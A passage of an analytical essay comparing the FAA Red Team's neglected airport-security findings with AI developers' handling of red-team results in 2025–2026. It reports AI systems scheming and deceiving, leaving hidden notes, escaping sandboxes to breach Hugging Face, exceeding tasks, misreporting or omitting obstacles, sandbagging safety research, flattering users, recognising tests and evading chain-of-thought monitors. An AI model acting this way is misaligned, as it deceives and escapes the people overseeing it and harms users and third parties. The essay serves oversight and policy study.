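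Some leaders also ignore red-team findings altogether because they fear losing prestige or having others question their judgment, according to Fortune (2018). Zenko saw another problem in how organizations choose leaders, and described a survey in which US Army colonels selected for promotion to general were less open to new ideas than the American public. In his view, the army wants steady officers who can carry out established plans, and those officers are less likely to welcome someone who challenges the plan.

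According to Zenko, FAA agents used rudimentary tactics to break in everywhere they wanted to and reported what they had done, but learned that nothing was happening in response. He added that arbitration reduced the FAA's small fines to almost nothing. If he was right, airlines had even less to fear than the maximum fine suggests.

Zenko seems to have relied heavily on Dzakovic, whom he described as the head of the Red Team, although Dzakovic was one of several team leaders. Craghill, a military reviewer, went further in *Red Team*, writing that the airlines and the FAA's leaders "consistently ignored" the team's findings. The Inspector General's findings about the FAA's follow-up contradict that claim.

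By their own accounts, Admiral Flynn's division and Garvey both found the Red Team's findings useful for seeking money from Congress and setting policy. But the team had no senior official who treated each failed test as a problem to be fixed.

More authority would probably have helped, but it would not have been enough. After 2001 the Transportation Security Administration both employed the screeners and tested them, so it did not need to persuade an airline to act. Yet in 2015 Zenko reported that government testers had recently smuggled fake explosives and guns past its checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Finding a hidden bomb is difficult even when the same agency controls the training, the equipment and the tests.

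### Good reasons to discount a red team

Managers are sometimes right to set aside a bad result. A red team can choose when to attack and often knows the system from the inside. If guards catch them, its agents show their identification and try again the next day, while a terrorist goes to prison. An attacker with only one chance may therefore avoid a route that a tester would use.

Testers can also be more skilled than any likely enemy. Steve Elson, a Red Team member and former Navy SEAL, told Zenko that SEALs could break into almost any secure site. When they did so with overwhelming force, the defenders gave up and learned nothing. He recommended starting with a simple attack and making it harder as the defenders improved.

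Zenko described a similar argument over computer security. National Security Agency hackers sometimes broke into military networks, and the commanders replied that the hackers were "just too good." The hackers responded by buying malicious software on the open web and taking screenshots of the purchase and the attack, to show that ordinary criminals had the means to do the same.

This objection only partly applies to the FAA's Red Team. An official could fairly have asked how many terrorists could build a device like the modular bomb unit. But agents also got through with guns, and the Inspector General's staff reached secure areas, in most cases without special skill. If the FAA thought the team's methods were unrealistic, it could have asked for tests of a difficulty between the standard objects and the modular bomb.

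Almost every defense also fails some test. Zenko said that the people he met who break into buildings and networks for a living "never fail." Suppose that 95 percent of badly run organizations and 85 percent of well-run ones would fail a particular test. A badly run organization would then be only about 1.1 times as likely to fail as a well-run one, so failing would be weak evidence of bad management. It would be only slightly stronger than the evidence for good screening from a decade without attacks, when attacks are rare. The result still identifies an attack that works, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the head of security.

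Budgets are another problem because finding weaknesses usually costs less than repairing them. Zenko estimated in 2016 that a small or medium-sized company could pay people about $10,000 to attack its computer network for two weeks. Repairing a serious flaw could take six months and a lot of money, although many other repairs take only a little time. A good red team therefore ranks its findings, and a sensible manager may decide not to fix the lowest-ranked ones.

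Good test results also deserve doubt. In a review on its website, the Council on Foreign Relations described a government service that checked organizations' networks for known weaknesses. Alan Paller, a security expert, warned that the service covered a small part of what could go wrong but gave clients a "get out of jail free card." The FAA's standard tests carried a similar risk because an airline could cite its good results.

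### What experiments and case studies can establish

The explanations rest on two very different kinds of evidence. In an experiment, researchers can choose at random who hears about a near miss, which lets them conclude that the information caused a difference in behavior. Dillon and Tinsley's work is therefore the best evidence that people mistake luck for safety. But their participants made individual decisions about imaginary missions. None of them had to persuade an airline, get a rule past the Office of Management and Budget or explain a delay to Congress, so the experiments cannot show how much the bias mattered at the FAA.

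Case studies follow decisions in real organizations over many years and can reveal causes that laboratory experiments would not, such as a fine that is cheaper than better training. Their main weakness is that researchers usually choose cases that ended badly. A Harvard Business Review article, quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), reported that multiple near misses had preceded "every disaster and business crisis we studied," and that managers had ignored or misread most of them.

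That pattern could appear even if ignoring warnings did no harm. Suppose 1,000 organizations receive a serious warning, 800 ignore it and 200 act on it, and 1 percent of each group later suffers a disaster. Researchers who study the ten disasters will find that eight of the organizations ignored a warning, which makes ignoring warnings look dangerous. They would also need to examine the 990 organizations without a disaster to learn that acting on the warning made no difference.

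Zenko avoided part of this problem by including successes, such as the planning for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. But he learned about red teams largely from red teamers, who are more likely to remember a boss who ignored good advice than one who sensibly rejected bad advice. Research like Madsen's is useful because an agency's records of near misses also cover missions that ended well. A comparable study of aviation security would follow hundreds of failed tests at airports that never had an attack and record what managers did about each one.

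### Telling judgment from neglect

A manager who has good reasons to set a finding aside can write them down. The record should include what the testers found, why the organization will not act, who made the decision and what would change it. One named person should be responsible for the finding until someone closes it, and testers should run a later test to check whether the reasons still hold.

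The FAA came closest to this standard in 1993, when it considered banning small knives and decided against it for practical reasons. But the decision depended on an assumption about what hijackers wanted, which the FAA's own analysts later had reason to question. A scheduled review would have given them an occasion to do so.

No comparable decision about the 1997 and 1998 checkpoint tests is public. Officials may have thought that the Red Team's methods were unrealistic, the machines were inadequate or better screeners would cost too much. Garvey and the Inspector General's witnesses gave such explanations only after the attacks, so it is hard to tell whether these were the real reasons or excuses made later.

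Paperwork can also hide neglect. In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, Zenko (2025) warned that skilled advocates can manipulate internal reviews and that leaders often reveal which answer they want. A retest is harder to manipulate if the testers use the same methods and give no warning.

A retest would also have taken little effort. Suppose screeners at an airport catch 10 percent of mock bombs, and the airline promises that training will raise this to 30 percent. The Red Team then runs 30 independent tests and considers the promise kept if screeners catch at least six bombs. Screeners will pass about 92 percent of the time if the training has worked, and fail about 93 percent of the time if nothing has changed. The Frankfurt series was about the same size, so the team could easily have run a retest like this.

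## What AI developers have done with red-team findings

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it do things its developer doesn't want, such as help with a crime, deceive its user or evade its restrictions. The testers may be the developer's staff, outside specialists or members of the public. The developer can respond to their findings by retraining the model, adding safeguards or withholding it from release.

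*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, treats developers' use of red-team results as an open question. Five cases from 2024 to 2026 ended in very different ways. In one case the warning came from staff impressions of a new model, and in another it came from security monitoring, rather than from red-teaming. The cases cannot show how often developers act on bad results, because outsiders rarely hear of a finding unless a company or a journalist publishes it.

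### An update released despite testers' doubts

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. But some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. The company went ahead because users liked the update, and later said this was "the wrong call."

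The A/B test was poor evidence on this point, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and thought these ratings had probably made the model more agreeable. The company was therefore judging the model partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to get.

The testers' warning was weak too. Managers can't tell what to fix from a vague sense that something is off, and harmless updates can also change a model's tone. The Red Team's reports of missed bombs were much more specific.

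By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen that the model was not working as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to let problems such as deception and hallucination block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. Until then it had used its tests for these two problems mainly to track progress, much as the FAA had treated its realistic bomb tests as training.

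### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model the group had encountered. The model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes to future instances of itself. Apollo said these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and repeated this in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*.

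Apollo did not think the early version could cause a catastrophe by scheming, but still advised against deploying it "either internally or externally." *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* reproduces this advice and Anthropic's reply. Anthropic said its own staff had made similar observations. It attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which Anthropic had not yet corrected when Apollo ran its tests.

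Anthropic released a later version and included Apollo's advice in the system card, a public document describing a model's safety tests. Anthropic therefore did not ignore the advice, which was about a version it never released. It remained uncertain how well the correction had worked.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a contributor called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final evaluations. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic had said that the known fault did not explain everything, and repeating Apollo's tests could have measured how much deception was left.

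### The unpublished government report

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" held a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in October 2024. The exercise was part of a program of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes a Wired investigation.

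The organizers drew the testers from the 30 best performers in an earlier online exercise with 457 participants, though The Decoder reports that about 40 testers took part at the conference. The targets included Meta's language model Llama, Synthesia's avatar generator, a modeling platform from Anote and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers reportedly found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to use.

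They wrote a report, but the government never published it. In *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant noted that this was in January 2025 and told readers to "draw your own conclusions." Several people told Wired that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

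This case comes closest of the five to suppression, but the evidence is thin. The sources who described a political motive were anonymous. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, while another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. No public document identifies who made the decision.

The companies that could act on the findings may still have learned them when the report was withheld from the public, since they had applied to enter their systems and their representatives attended. The decision affected other developers and the public more, because they could not learn from the 139 failures. However, Kennedy and colleagues presented findings from the exercise at a workshop in 2025. The government has also published some red-team results since then, including *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming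 Competition*, from CAISI, a center within NIST.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on difficult cybersecurity tasks and were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on August 26. Both describe earlier warnings.

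| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | No escalation to the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
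| July 4–5 | A shared software service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known routes and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping evaluations and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized this as a failure to notice and act on several signs. The June alarm is the hardest to excuse, because the responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. Eight days later, the leaders of incident response still did not know that the message board existed, according to OpenAI's technical report. The people who knew about the problem were not the ones deciding what to do, as at the FAA, where headquarters and the field offices each held part of the record.

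There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI hid the warnings. The company has conceded that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response." When an agent left a note in May asking for a missing file, it may have seemed merely odd.

The argument that acting on warnings would have prevented an attack is much stronger for this breach than for September 11. The attackers were programs in OpenAI's own evaluations, so OpenAI could have stopped them by keeping the evaluations switched off. Repairing the known flaws was not enough, because on July 8, the day after the evaluations resumed, agents reached the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about.

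OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which warnings staff must escalate and who can stop a test. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what the agents had done, and the next incident may be different.

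An early test came on September 20, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. Detection had improved greatly since July, but the response was slow by the standard of the 30-minute rule. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models.

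### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it announced that it would not, because its own tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its assigned task without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

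Jain said the model had become less "lazy," meaning less likely to slacken when a task was hard, but OpenAI also needed it to stop when continuing would be unsafe or unauthorized. The company had listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face breach.

This is the clearest of the five cases in which a bad result stopped a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result, so nothing in the process would have stopped a less cautious management from releasing the model.

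OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on November 17. By then it had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new model's system card at length. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly on most alignment evaluations to GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since September, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported on its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating the cause.

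OpenAI gave poor reporting to users as one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better at this than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't easily compare the two. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* noted that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations that the original news report did not identify.

### Comparison with the FAA

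Unlike the FAA, which did not employ the screeners it tested, AI developers test their own products, so they can retrain or withdraw a model. OpenAI, for example, undid the GPT-4o update within days. But developers can do this only while they control the model, and Meta cannot recall copies of Llama that other people have already downloaded.

Testing one's own product also creates a conflict of interest. The FAA had to consider the airlines' costs, but it did not earn money from ticket sales. An AI company that delays a model loses revenue and may fall behind its competitors.

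Another difference is that AI developers publish red-team findings in system cards, while the FAA kept its detection rates secret after 1997. However, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of Google and OpenAI for publishing some cards late or not at all.

| Question | FAA Red Team | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a finding block operation or release? | No, and it could not support a fine | Yes, if the developer agrees |
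| Does anyone track and retest fixes? | No tracking system; one documented follow-up trip | Developers can rerun their tests; outsiders may not get to check |
| Do testers learn what followed? | Seldom | Sometimes |
| May testers publish? | Not the detailed results | Often only with redactions |
| Does the tested party know about the test? | Usually not, though former agents alleged warnings | Models often show signs of recognizing a test |

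After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*. This earlier check matters because a rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped the model mainly responsible for the breach, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Retesting is easier for AI developers than it was for the FAA, because they can run the same automated tests on every new version. Independent retests are harder to arrange. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds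 of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Similar assurances that the FAA gave about airport doors in 1999 turned out to be wrong.

Still, METR and Redwood at least heard what OpenAI claimed to have done about their findings, while Red Team members seldom heard what the FAA had done about theirs. Apollo also received a written answer from Anthropic. The participant in the government exercise, by contrast, credited the press with making the work public.

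Companies have usually kept some control over what outside testers publish. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what had been removed.

METR got better terms for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the full details were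 commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

Like the FAA's fear of helping attackers, this is a legitimate reason for secrecy that can also shield a company from criticism. Disclosing that material was redacted keeps readers from mistaking a partial account for a complete one, though it does not solve the problem. METR also has some financial independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

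### Models that recognize tests

Dzakovic believed that advance notice had spoiled some of the Red Team's tests of CTX machines. AI testers face a similar problem even without advance notice, because a model may detect from an artificial detail in the task that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment," as Transformer, a newsletter on AI, reported. On September 9, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of evaluation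 awareness in November. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and testers see no misbehavior in 100 independent tests, they can learn how it behaves outside testing only from the tests it didn't recognize.

| Tests the model recognized | Informative tests | 95% upper limit on misbehavior when it does not recognize a test |
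|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 41 | 59 | 5% |
| 95 | 5 | 45% |

The result would still be useful if the model recognized 41 of the tests, but the testers would have learned very little if it recognized 95. They usually cannot tell how many it recognized, because a model may recognize a test without showing any sign of it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra has already done this.

The assumption may be too pessimistic, because a model can write that it is probably being tested and then behave as it would have anyway. A failure in a recognized test is also more informative than a success. A screener who misses a bomb after a warning would probably do no better without the warning, and a model that deceives its user in a test it has recognized still gives the developer something to investigate.

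More realistic tests should help, and the Red Team tried to make its own more realistic by using cluttered bags. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misbehavior based on simulations of real coding work by OpenAI employees.

Developers can also learn from ordinary use. OpenAI researchers noticed that when they gave GPT-6 Astra safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then built an evaluation that presented matched tasks as either safety research or capabilities work. Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16 percent when they were presented as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behavior as misalignment. The researcher Marcus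 Williams said there was no evidence that it was strategic, and that the model might have considered the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly.

OpenAI published this finding itself after releasing the model, even though it reflected badly on a product the company was selling. The FAA did nothing comparable with the Red Team's results. But OpenAI found the problem only because its staff were using the model for the affected kind of work and noticed something was wrong.

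### Outside evaluators and new rules in 2026

The most concrete change in 2026 was that companies gave outside evaluators more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

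Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Both companies connected these arrangements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The arrangements are in operation but voluntary. An evaluator with good access can find a problem and tell the public about it, but cannot make the company fix it or stop a release.

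A US government framework would give officials 30 days to examine a model before its release and test how well it breaks into computers, according to The Spectator's *America's lead over China in the AI race is fragile*. Participation is officially voluntary, but the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, warned that the government might enforce it in practice.

The framework is also largely classified. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported complaints about the secrecy from several sides. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wanted frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency whose work the public could see and question.

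Laws that require companies to report incidents may also miss some important ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* questioned whether Europe's reporting rules covered the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had never released it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Members of the FAA's Red Team never had a right to such updates. The act does not require outside audits.

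For dangers to the public, the protection covers only catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It almost certainly would not cover a tester who thought that GPT-4o's behavior felt slightly off, but it might cover an employee who warned that agents were escaping their test environment, depending on how much harm the agents could do.
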